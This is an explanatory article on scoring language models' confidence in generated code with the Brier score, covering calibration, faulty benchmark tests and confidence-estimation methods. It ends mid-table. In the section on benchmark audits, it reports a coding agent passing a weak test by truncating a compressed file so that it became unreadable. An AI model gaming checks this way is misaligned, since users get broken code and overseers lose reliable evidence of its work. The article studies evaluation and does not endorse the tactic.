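# The Brier score as a measure of how well language models' confidence predicts code correctness

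## Why a code model's confidence needs a score

The Brier score measures how good probability forecasts are. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Weather forecasters used it first, and researchers now apply it to language models that write code. In this case, the event is that a piece of generated code is correct, and the forecast is a number between 0 and 1 called the *confidence*. A confidence of 0.8 forecasts an 80% chance that the code is correct. The confidence may come from the model that wrote the code or from a separate method, and the word *scorer* covers both.

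### Code, tests and confidence

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or an indent. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the programmer's request and the code so far. The software running the model then picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

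Nothing in this loop checks the code. The probabilities measure how likely text is to come next, and likely text can contain a bug. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested thousands of single-line completions by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period. Of the lines whose tokens had an average probability above 90%, only 52% passed. Today's coding agents, language models that can use tools, run their own code and repair it before handing it over. This catches many mistakes, but a finished change can still be wrong.

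Generated code is usually checked with a set of tests. A test is a small program that calls the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that should return the median of a list, one test might supply the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and expect 2. Code gets the *correctness label* 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The share of outputs with label 1 is the *base rate*. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, applies the same idea to whole projects. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model receives an existing codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

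A probability that code is correct is useful when there are no adequate tests to settle the question. In daily work, programmers often ask for code that no test covers yet. Benchmarks have tests, written beforehand and kept from the model, so researchers can use them to check whether a scorer's probabilities are reliable.

A code model's confidence can help a development team decide what to do with each piece of code. Spiess and colleagues sketch a policy that a team might adopt, in which it accepts high-confidence code after a light review, reviews medium-confidence code carefully, and rejects low-confidence code or changes the request and tries again. This policy saves work only if the model's confidence matches how often its code is correct. If nine in ten programs with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, the team can work out how many bugs a light review will let through. If only seven in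 ten are correct, the same policy lets through three times as many faulty programs as the team expected.

This matters more in late 2026 than when the research began, because developers now have to decide what to do with much more code. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that more than 40% of September's pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

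Coding agents have increased the amount of code to review, but human attention has not grown to match. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed software work at 718 firms and estimated that adopting coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished output rose by much less, and the increase was not distinguishable from zero. They attribute the shortfall to review, because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey and has an interest in the result, but the result agrees with what Chen and Stratton found in activity records. Trustworthy confidence from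 the model would help reviewers decide where to look first.

### What it means for a probability to be right

The standard definition of *calibration* comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is this agreement at every level the forecaster uses, so it should also rain on about 20% of the 20% days and about 90% of the 90% days. The same definition applies to code, so about 70% of the programs to which a scorer gives 0.7 should be correct.

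Consider an invented set of 100 generated programs, for which a scorer uses just three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Programs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The base rate is 0.5. This scorer is overconfident at every level, because its confidence is higher than the share of programs that are correct. The gap is large at 0.9 and 0.6 and small at 0.2. Its confidence is still informative, because programs with higher confidence are correct more often. Someone with time to check only 20 programs for faults would do well to start with those at 0.2.

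The table needed 100 programs because one program can't show whether a scorer's confidence is accurate. Suppose a scorer gives a program a 0.8 chance of passing its tests, and the program fails. The scorer could still be right, since one in five programs scored 0.8 should fail. A pass wouldn't show that the scorer was right either, because a pass is just as consistent with a confidence of 0.6 or 0.95. A single result can refute only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1.

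Scoring a forecast only by whether it falls on the correct side of 0.5 treats confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 as equally right when the program passes and equally wrong when it fails. This discards the difference between them, which is the whole reason for having a probability instead of a yes or no.

It is also odd to speak of the chance that a finished program is correct, because the program already meets its tests or doesn't, whereas tomorrow's rain arguably still depends on luck. The 0.8 describes how far the scorer's evidence settles whether the program is correct. It means that about 80% of the programs that this scorer rates similarly should be correct. This can be tested on 100 such programs, where 78 passes would fit comfortably and 55 would not.

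Calibration over a group of tasks does not guarantee calibration on each kind of task in it, and a group can include tasks as different as a sorting exercise and a change to a payment system. For example, a scorer could give a confidence of 0.8 to equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with correct code for 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. It would be perfectly calibrated overall, since 80% of the code is correct, but a team that works only on hard tasks would find it overconfident.

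### Why calibration is not enough

If a different scorer gave 0.5 to each of the same 100 programs, it would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them are correct. But it would be useless for the policy of accepting, reviewing or rejecting programs. All 100 would receive the same treatment, and a reviewer with limited time would have no reason to check one before another. Anyone who knows the base rate from past experience could produce these forecasts without looking at the code.

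Another scorer might have the opposite fault. It gives 0.9 to each of the 50 correct programs and 0.6 to each of the 50 incorrect ones. It ranks every correct program above every incorrect one, but its probabilities are wrong. Six in ten of the programs at 0.6 should be correct, and none are. A team that accepts every program scored above 0.5 would accept all 50 incorrect ones. The confidences also add up to an expected 75 correct programs, but the batch has only 50.

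The ranking is still useful. Someone with correctness labels for a few dozen of these programs would soon notice that a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 separates correct programs from incorrect ones, and could adjust the confidences accordingly. Without labels, they couldn't find this cutoff from the confidences alone.

A scorer can get a perfect calibration score without distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, and a perfect ranking score even if its probabilities are misleading. The Brier score penalizes both faults because it compares each program's confidence with that program's label.

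### From rain forecasts to code

Glenn Brier, a statistician at the United States Weather Bureau, published the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Meteorologists had by then disputed how to score forecasts for more than half a century. Brier complained that a forecaster who knows how the score works may find it easier to focus on the score than on the weather. Such a forecaster is "hedging" or "playing the system" when he reports whatever earns the best marks, even if it differs from what he thinks will happen. Brier wanted a system that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and thought this was possible when forecasts are expressed as probabilities.

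His illustration is a set of ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, on occasions when it rained three times. They score 0.19. A forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another does best by giving the overall frequency, 0.3, every time, which scores 0.42. One who relied on a long-run climate average of, say, 0.2 would score 0.44. The real forecasts beat both, so they contained some skill, and the small difference between 0.42 and 0.44 is the credit for sensing that the period as a whole would be wetter than normal. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The version now usual for yes-or-no events counts one of the two and halves all these figures.)

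Brier also wrote that calibration, a good match between forecast and observed frequencies, is not enough to show how useful forecasts are. One must also know how often the forecaster uses each probability level, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1. By then, the Weather Bureau had tried the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed some of the criticism it received there to forecasters being disillusioned to find how seldom they could predict rain with much certainty.

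The Brier score came to be used for code through research on a broader question, whether language models can judge their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" was its confidence. The questions ranged from trivia and arithmetic to HumanEval, a collection of Python programming problems with tests. The team reported Brier scores because some methods were better at separating right answers from wrong ones while others were better calibrated, and it wanted one figure that reflected both.

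Both faults described above appeared in the results. With a fixed, general prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher confidence to correct answers than to incorrect ones, but the values were not calibrated. In arithmetic, it gave almost every answer, right or wrong, a confidence above 0.5. Putting twenty examples from the task into the prompt helped, mainly by improving calibration. The smallest models had the other fault. They got nearly every programming problem wrong and gave nearly every attempt a confidence close to 0. They looked well calibrated because they made what Kadavath and colleagues call "trivial predictions".

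The Brier score also has this last difficulty, so it means little without the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. If code is nearly always wrong, a model that reports confidence near 0 gets a very low score, which counts as very good. For this reason, scores on HumanEval did not improve as models grew, even though the larger models were better at judging answers.

In a further experiment, the team trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. HumanEval was too small for this, so the team collected 8,000 Python functions from GitHub, each with passing tests that covered at least half of its lines, and set 2,000 aside for evaluation. A 52-billion-parameter model trained to make these predictions only on trivia questions had a Brier score of 0.164 on the Python functions. When the training also included Python functions, arithmetic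 and a task of filling in missing words, the score fell to 0.109. The label was 1 if more than half of the model's sampled attempts passed, so the predictions apply to a problem rather than a particular program. Still, the results showed that the ability to predict which trivia questions a model will answer correctly carries over only partly to code.

Those models are now outdated, and most had only basic training on large amounts of text. The paper warns that models with further training for a specific purpose would be less well calibrated, and nearly all coding models in use today have had a great deal of such training. Studies devoted to code appeared from 2024. Spiess and colleagues tested models on writing whole functions, completing single lines and repairing bugs, and found their confidence mostly poorly calibrated before any correction. By April 2026, *Fine-grained Approaches for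 Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) had examined calibration in code revision, where the model changes existing code.

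## Choosing the correctness labels and the confidence scores

The Brier score compares a model's confidence in each program with a correctness label. Evaluators have to choose the label first because it defines what the confidence is meant to predict. The label could record whether a program matches the text of the original programmer's code, passes the project's tests or withstands an attacker. These outcomes have different probabilities, so a confidence that is accurate for one can be far off for another.

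### What counts as correct

Exact match is the easiest criterion to apply. Researchers hide a line of existing code, have the model fill the gap, and give the label 1 if the result is identical to the hidden line. They don't have to run any code, but a correct line that is written differently gets a 0. Spiess and colleagues compared exact match with test results on 1,988 functions from open-source Python projects. GPT-3.5's lines passed the tests 33% of the time and matched the original 24% of the time. By our calculation, about a third of the passing lines differed from the original, though the paper says about half. Of the lines that did match, 6.89% failed the tests because some tests were "flaky", meaning that their result depends on the network, the order of execution or some other circumstance outside the code.

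How well the confidence predicted correctness depended on the label. Spiess and colleagues multiplied the token probabilities of each line to get a confidence, then adjusted it with a standard correction called Platt scaling. The corrected confidence had a Brier score 38% lower than always stating the base rate when correctness meant an exact match, but only 7% lower when it meant passing the tests. This makes sense because a token probability estimates which text comes next, and an exact match means the generated text is what actually came next.

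Most research on code now counts a program as correct if it passes all the tests, which accepts any correct way of writing it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used a similar criterion for database queries in *Functional Entropy*. They ran each generated query and compared its output with that of a reference query. Comparing outputs on a single database is like running a single test, so an incorrect query can pass. For example, a query for orders above 100 dollars and a query for orders of at least 100 dollars return the same rows if nobody ordered for exactly 100. A correct query can also fail, for example because it returns the rows in another order and the comparison doesn't allow for that.

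Reference solutions can be wrong too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a check of 97 programs that code-review benchmarks treat as correct but that a reviewing model had rejected. Nobody had yet shown any of them to be faulty. Of these, 39 had a real defect and 29 were ambiguous. Neither 0 nor 1 is really the right label for an ambiguous program.

### How often the tests are wrong

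Several groups audited coding benchmarks in 2026 and found that code can pass the official tests and still be wrong. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 attempts by coding agents that had passed the official tests of five current benchmarks. For each attempt, an auditing agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote new tests for any that the attempt seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour. By this standard, 1,545 attempts (34.4%) were wrong. In one case, the official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and the coding agent passed it by cutting off the end of the file, which made the file unreadable.

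Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and repaired 391 and discarded 89. By our count from their list of defects, 403 of these 480 tasks had a fault that fails correct code, such as a broken grading setup or a test for behaviour not mentioned in the task. In one task, the instructions led two agents to report the name "Sample.app", while the hidden test expected "Sample". Only 56 of the 480 had a fault that makes the task too easy or lets incomplete code pass.

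These audits are compatible because they covered different cases. Yao and colleagues examined only passes, so they could not find correct code that had failed. Dan and colleagues ran agents on every task but investigated only the failures, and they looked for weak tests by reading the tasks without running anything. Their figures also count tasks, and a faulty task does not necessarily mislabel every attempt.

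Repairing a benchmark can leave it too easy for a study of confidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which leaves about four failures. That is too few to tell whether a scorer gives low confidence to wrong code, so such a study needs tasks that the model gets wrong more often.

### What faulty tests do to the score

Suppose that wrong code passes the tests at rate *a* and correct code fails them at rate *b*. Take all the programs at one level of confidence, and let *q* be the share that are truly correct. The correct ones add *q*(1 − *b*) to the share that passes, and the wrong ones add (1 − *q*)*a*. So

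observed share = *q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*.

This is a straight line with slope 1 − *a* − *b*. If the true shares at two levels differ by 30 percentage points, the observed shares differ by only 30 × (1 − *a* − *b*) percentage points.

The loss also reduces *resolution*, the part of the Brier score that rewards separating correct code from incorrect code. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share correct at each confidence level and the base rate. The base rate follows the same linear formula as those shares, so every distance is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, and resolution is multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*)². With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, resolution is multiplied by 0.81, a 19% reduction.

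In the example of 100 programs, these tests would have the following effect:

| Confidence | Programs | Truly correct | Expected to pass if *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 70% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 40% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 15% | 23.5% |
| All | 100 | 50% | 55% |

Resolution falls from 0.0475 to 0.0385. At a confidence of 0.9, the scorer was overconfident by 20 points and now appears overconfident by 17. At 0.2, it was overconfident by 5 points and now appears underconfident by 3.5. Weak tests therefore make an overconfident scorer look less overconfident than it is, and they make a perfectly calibrated one look underconfident.

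One audit provides enough numbers to estimate both rates. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) repaired the descriptions, solutions and tests of a set of Python tasks, then regraded 1,890 stored programs. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the share correct rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. That small change conceals the effect of the faults, because only about 166 programs failed the new tests and the old tests had passed half of them. If the new labels are right, *a* was about 0.50 and *b* about 0.05 (our calculation). The old labels would then have hidden about four fifths of a scorer's resolution.

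Another figure from the same audit agrees with this estimate. If the old tests have the same error rates for two models, they should multiply the gap between the models' pass rates by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.45. Siddeeq and colleagues found a gap between the best and worst models of 11.9 points under the old tests and 23.7 points under the new ones, a ratio of 0.50. The estimate of *b* may be somewhat high, since the models wrote their programs from the repaired descriptions, which the old tests did not always fit.

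The share of wrong programs that pass the tests, *a*, is different from the share of passing programs that are wrong. In CodeAssay, half of the wrong programs had passed the old tests, but under 5% of the programs that passed were wrong, because most programs were correct. The 34.4% that Yao and colleagues report is also the share of passing code that is wrong, not *a*. Another 4,375 attempts in their data had failed the official tests. If all of those were truly wrong, *a* was about 0.26, and a scorer evaluated on the official labels would lose about 45% of its resolution (our calculation).

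In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) verified bugs in 589 (2.9%) of 20,375 accepted programs from the programming contest site AtCoder. People wrote these programs, and the sample can't give a value for *a* because it contains only accepted ones. The study still shows a risk of replacing weak tests with aggressive ones. Xie and colleagues discarded another 1,094 suspect programs because the only inputs that broke them violated the rules of the problem. Without that check, the audit would have failed many programs that do what the problem requires.

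The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same at every level of confidence, but they may not be. Wrong code that looks right may both receive high confidence and pass weak tests. Suppose that wrong code in the example passes 20% of the time at confidence 0.9 and never at the lower levels. The observed shares become 76%, 40% and 15%, and resolution rises from 0.0475 to 0.0604, so the scorer looks better because it gave high confidence to wrong code that the tests missed. A team can check for this by regrading a sample of programs with better tests and comparing the original tests' error rates at high and low confidence.

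### Security as a separate label

Code can pass every functional test and still be vulnerable to attack. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models solve 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular vulnerability. Each task has ordinary tests and exploit tests, which attack the code. A program counted as functional if it passed all the ordinary tests, and as secure if it also passed the exploit tests. In separate requests, the researchers asked each model how likely its program was to be functionally correct and how likely it was to be secure. They elicited confidence the same way both times, but the question and the label changed.

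The table shows their results, averaged over six levels of randomness in the models' output. We calculated the fourth column. Always stating the base rate *p* gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*).

| Model | Label | Base rate | Brier score of stating the base rate | Brier score of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Functional | 35.6% | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Secure | 14.0% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
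| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Functional | 54.0% | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Secure | 16.8% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Functional | 14.0% | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Secure | 6.2% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models estimate the security of their code more reliably than its function. The Brier scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because secure programs were rarer, and a rare event is easier to score well on. Compared with always predicting the base rate, GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was 2.4 times as high for function and 2.7 times as high for security, while the other two models still did better on security. But another table in the paper gives higher security scores (0.38, 0.26 and 0.37) for what appears to be the same measurement, and with those, all three models did worse on security relative to the base rate. The average gap between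 confidence and outcome is smaller for security in both tables, so the conclusion may hold for calibration alone. In every row, though, the model's confidence scored worse than the base rate.

The security question also did not match the label, because it told the model to assume that the code passed the functional tests, whereas the label required the code to actually pass them. About 39% of GPT-4o-mini's functional programs were secure (our calculation). If the same held for the other programs, a model that answered the question perfectly would have stated 39% on average, and would have looked badly overconfident against a base rate of 14%. When Siddiq and colleagues kept only the programs that passed the functional tests, their measure of miscalibration fell by 31% to 39%. They attribute this to hidden details of the test environment that make code fail, but the wording of the question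 probably explains part of it. A question that asks a model for its confidence should describe the same event as the label.

### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest scorers combine the probabilities that the model computed for its own tokens. If a program has *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L, then

- the product is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L,
- the geometric mean is the product raised to the power 1/*L*,
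- the minimum is the smallest of *p*₁ to *p*_L.

Three invented programs show how differently these behave:

| Program | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, each 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 500 tokens, each 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 tokens, one 0.3 and the rest 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the program gets longer. The geometric mean corrects for length, but one doubtful token barely lowers it, even though that token could be the wrong operator that breaks the program. The minimum depends only on the least probable token. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) proposes a compromise between these, averaging the uncertainty of the five most uncertain tokens. The paper measures the uncertainty at each position by the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, taken over all the tokens that could have come next. Entropy is 0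 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

These scorers need no further calls to the model, but they work only if the company running the model reveals the token probabilities. Siddiq and colleagues could not get them for Qwen3-Coder-Next from the service they used, even though the model's weights are public.

A different approach is to have the model solve the problem again several times and see whether the programs agree. Comparing the text would be too strict, since two programs can do the same thing in different words. Bouchard and colleagues therefore ask a language model whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. Their *functional equivalence rate* is the share of the new programs that are equivalent to the original one:

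equivalence rate = (number of equivalent new programs) / *m*,

where *m* is the number of new programs, 10 in their experiments. Their *functional entropy* starts by sorting all *m* + 1 programs into groups that behave alike. If *P* is the share of programs in a group, the entropy is −Σ *P* log *P* over the groups, and the confidence is

1 − entropy / log(*m* + 1).

It is 1 if all the programs behave alike and 0 if no two do.

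Suppose 11 programs fall into groups of 8, 2 and 1. If the original is in the group of 8, its equivalence rate is 7/10. If it is in the group of 2, the rate is 1/10. The confidence from functional entropy is 0.68 in both cases, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. It measures how consistent the model's answers to the problem are, and doesn't distinguish a typical answer from an outlier.

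Measuring confidence by agreement takes a lot of computation. Each program needs 10 further generations, plus 10 comparisons for the equivalence rate and between 10 and 55 for the grouping (our calculation from Bouchard and colleagues' procedure). The comparisons can be wrong, although Bouchard and colleagues report that when the judging model called two programs equivalent, running them confirmed it 93% to 97% of the time. A model may also misread the task the same way every time, in which case all 11 programs agree but are wrong.

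It is cheaper to ask the model about its own work. One way is the true-or-false question that Kadavath and colleagues used, and the resulting confidence is usually written P(True). Some of the probability may go to words other than "True" and "False", so Spiess and colleagues also tried dividing by the total for those two:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

This takes one short call and needs token probabilities. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues use a version that draws several samples, which takes more computation. A stated percentage needs only text output, so it works with any model. Bouchard and colleagues offer the model six options from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and convert the answer to a number from 0 to 1, while Siddiq and colleagues ask for the number directly.

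The remaining approach reads the model's internal activations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and estimates whether the program is correct:

confidence = *f*(*h*_t),

where *h*_t is the hidden state at token *t* and researchers fit *f* to programs with known labels. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, built probes for four models with public weights, whose hidden states have between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers.

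Klassert used the final layer and compared the first and last tokens of the whole response and of the code. The hidden state of a late token can reflect everything written before it. For *f*, Klassert tried a small neural network and XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A more elaborate probe uses an LSTM, a network with a running memory, to read the hidden states of all the code tokens in order, but it brought no consistent gain.

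Fitting a probe requires access to the inside of the model and thousands of labelled programs, but once fitted, it takes very little compute per program. Klassert also had to replay each finished program through separate software, because the fast software that generated it does not expose hidden states, and the two produced slightly different token probabilities. Faulty labels also affect what a probe learns. If wrong code often passes the tests, the probe learns to predict whether code will pass rather than whether it is correct.

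### When a number between 0 and 1 is not a probability

All these scorers can produce numbers between 0 and 1, but a number in that range need not be the probability that the code is correct. The product of token probabilities is the probability that the model would write this exact text, and it falls with length whether or not the code is correct. Renaming a variable produces another correct program with its own small probability, so even a model that always solves the problem spreads its probability over many texts. A product of 0.007 for a 500-token program is therefore almost no evidence of whether the program works.

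The equivalence rate estimates the chance that another attempt would behave the same way, and this would equal the chance that the program is correct only by coincidence. The geometric mean is not the probability of any event. Bouchard and colleagues also test a scorer that converts programs to vectors, measures their cosine similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, then halves the result and adds 0.5. Two programs with a cosine similarity of 0 therefore score 0.5, which does not mean that either has an even chance of working.

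Ranks are also unsuitable for computing Brier scores, because a program's rank depends on the other programs in the evaluation set. *Code Is More Than Text* combines several scores by replacing each with its rank in the set, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A program at 0.8 is more uncertain than about 80% of the others, and would get a different number in a different set. For this reason, the paper rightly does not report Brier scores.

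When a confidence score is not produced as a probability that the code is correct, its raw Brier score mostly measures whether its scale happens to suit the task. Such confidence scores need recalibration on labelled data before the Brier score shows much about how informative they are. But it is fair to score a stated percentage as given, because the model was asked for a probability.

### Outputs that don't fit the table

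Some responses contain no code. Klassert limited responses to 4,000 tokens, and some models used them all on reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, between 10% and 50% of the responses had no program to test, and Klassert left them out. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, 87.5% of the remaining programs were correct, but by our calculation only 44% of all responses were.

Keeping responses that contain no code also distorts the score. A simple script can detect that the code is missing and assign a confidence of 0, which is a perfect forecast and adds nothing to the sum of squared gaps. If half of a model's responses contained no code, this would halve its Brier score. It is better to compute the score only on responses that contain code and to report how many did not. Code that does not compile should be kept and labelled 0, because the confidence score is meant to predict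 such failures. Siddiq and colleagues did this for changes to whole projects, counting any that failed to build as insecure.

When a model did not state a confidence, Spiess and colleagues asked up to three more times and then filled in 0.5. They later doubted this choice because it may have put too many values at 0.5. For Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, 14% of the confidences were exactly 0.5, although some of these may have been real answers. A confidence of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum whether or not the program is correct. Dropping the program is worse, since a model could then improve its score by giving no confidence on hard cases. A reasonable default is the base rate from separate data, and the report should state how often it was used.

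If researchers draw several programs per problem, they should score each program against its own label. Klassert drew 10 per problem, and Siddiq and colleagues drew 20 at each setting. If researchers want every problem to count equally, they should average the scores within each problem first, because after some outputs have dropped out, one problem may have ten programs left and another only one. Ten programs for one problem also carry less information than ten for different problems, which affects the margin of error. If a model repairs its code before returning it, as in CodeAssay, the confidence and the label must both refer to the final version.

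Researchers should also keep all programs for the same problem together when they divide their data. A probe fitted on nine solutions to a problem may rely on features specific to that problem when it scores the tenth, and so perform better than it would on new problems. Klassert therefore assigned whole problems to the fitting, tuning and test sets, in a 60/20/20 split. The same rule applies to anything else fitted to the labels, including a recalibration.

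The scorer must not use the labels of the programs it is evaluated on. Siddiq and colleagues report one confidence that does, the share of a task's 20 programs that passed the same tests used for labelling. Its Brier score is between 0.00 and 0.03, far better than any other in the study, but it can't be computed for code that has no tests. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the scorer that runs programs avoids this problem by using 10 tests that the model writes. The confidence is the share of these tests that the program passes, and the official tests are used only to assign the label.

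## Computing the Brier score and why truthful probabilities minimise it

The Brier score uses two numbers for each program, the stated confidence *p* and the correctness label *y*. It squares the difference between them and averages the squares over all *N* programs:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The best possible score is 0, which requires a confidence of 1 for every correct program and 0 for every incorrect one. The worst is 1, for a scorer that does the reverse. In the example of 100 programs, the squared errors add up as follows:

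| Confidence | Correct programs | Squared error of each | Incorrect programs | Squared error of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.81 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 0.16 | 18 | 0.36 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.64 | 17 | 0.04 | 2.6 |
| All | 50 | | 50 | | 23.5 |

Dividing 23.5 by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.235. The 15 incorrect programs given 0.9 contribute 12.15 of the 23.5, more than half. Giving every program the base rate of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the example scorer is only slightly better. Its skill score is 0.06, where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect.

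Some papers and software use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes and so gives twice the usual score, or 0.47 for the example scorer. A constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 under the usual formula and 0.5 under the original. Scores from two sources are directly comparable only if both use the same formula.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose a program has probability *q* of being correct and the scorer states *p*. With probability *q* the label is 1 and the squared error is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *q* the label is 0 and the squared error is *p*². The expected score is

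*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The choice of *p* affects only the first term, (*p* − *q*)², which is 0 if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore gives a better expected score than stating any other number. This makes the Brier score a *strictly proper scoring rule*. If a rule is merely proper, other statements may tie with the truth but can't have a better expected score.

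The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the expected Brier score of a truthful forecast. It is highest at *q* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

In the example, 70% of the programs at 0.9 were correct. If their true probability of being correct was 0.7, stating 0.9 adds 0.2² = 0.04 per program to the unavoidable expected score of 0.21. Stating 0.5 would have added the same amount, because the penalty depends only on the distance between the stated and true probabilities.

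The proof concerns expected scores, so exaggerated confidence can still get a lower, and therefore better, score on a single program. If a program with a true probability of 0.7 turns out correct, a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 and a truthful 0.7 scores 0.09. Over many such programs, exaggeration worsens the average score because it adds more in total to the scores of incorrect programs than it takes off the scores of correct ones.

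The true probability here depends on the scorer's evidence. That evidence may support 0.6 for a scorer that reads only the programmer's request and 0.95 for one that also reads the code. The proof shows that each scorer minimises its expected Brier score by reporting the probability its own evidence supports, but it doesn't show that their evidence is equally good.

Brier worried that forecasters would say whatever earned the best score. Most language models have no such motive, but researchers do try to improve the models' scores by testing different prompts, comparing scorers and fitting corrections to labelled data. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, confidences closer to the true probability that the code is correct get a better expected score.

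A scorer also does worse if its confidence varies at random. Many models state their confidence in sampled text, so the same program can get 0.6 on one run and 0.8 on the next. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this raises the expected Brier score by exactly the variance of the stated number. If the model states 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, its expected score is 0.01 higher than if it always stated 0.7.

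### Why absolute error and ECE fail

It may seem simpler to average the plain distance between confidence and label, without squaring it. The expected absolute error is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

The expected absolute error is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest value is always at one end: at 1 if the true probability *q* is above 0.5, and at 0 if *q* is below 0.5. For a program with a true probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30. This happens because the median of a set of numbers minimizes absolute error, whereas the mean minimizes squared error. The median of a set of 0s and 1s is normally 0 or 1, but their mean is the share of 1s, which is the probability we want.

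A different problem affects *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and the share correct among programs with similar confidence. A scorer that states 0.5 for all 100 programs in the example gets a perfect ECE of zero because half of them are correct, even though its scores do not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but uses proper scores to decide between methods.

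Stating the true probabilities can even give a worse expected ECE than stating the base rate. Suppose ten programs each have a 0.9 chance of being correct and ten others each have a 0.1 chance. By our calculation, a scorer that states these probabilities has an expected ECE of 0.070, because the share of correct programs in each group of ten can differ from 0.9 or 0.1 by chance. Stating 0.5 for all 20 puts them in one group, where some of these differences cancel, and the expected ECE is 0.050. The expected Brier score is better for the true probabilities, at 0.09 compared with 0.25 for the constant 0.5.

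The following table applies four measures to the example of 100 programs, with different confidences for the three groups. Lower is better throughout.

| Confidences for the groups of 50, 30 and 20 | Absolute error | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.15 (the observed shares) | 0.405 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.592 |
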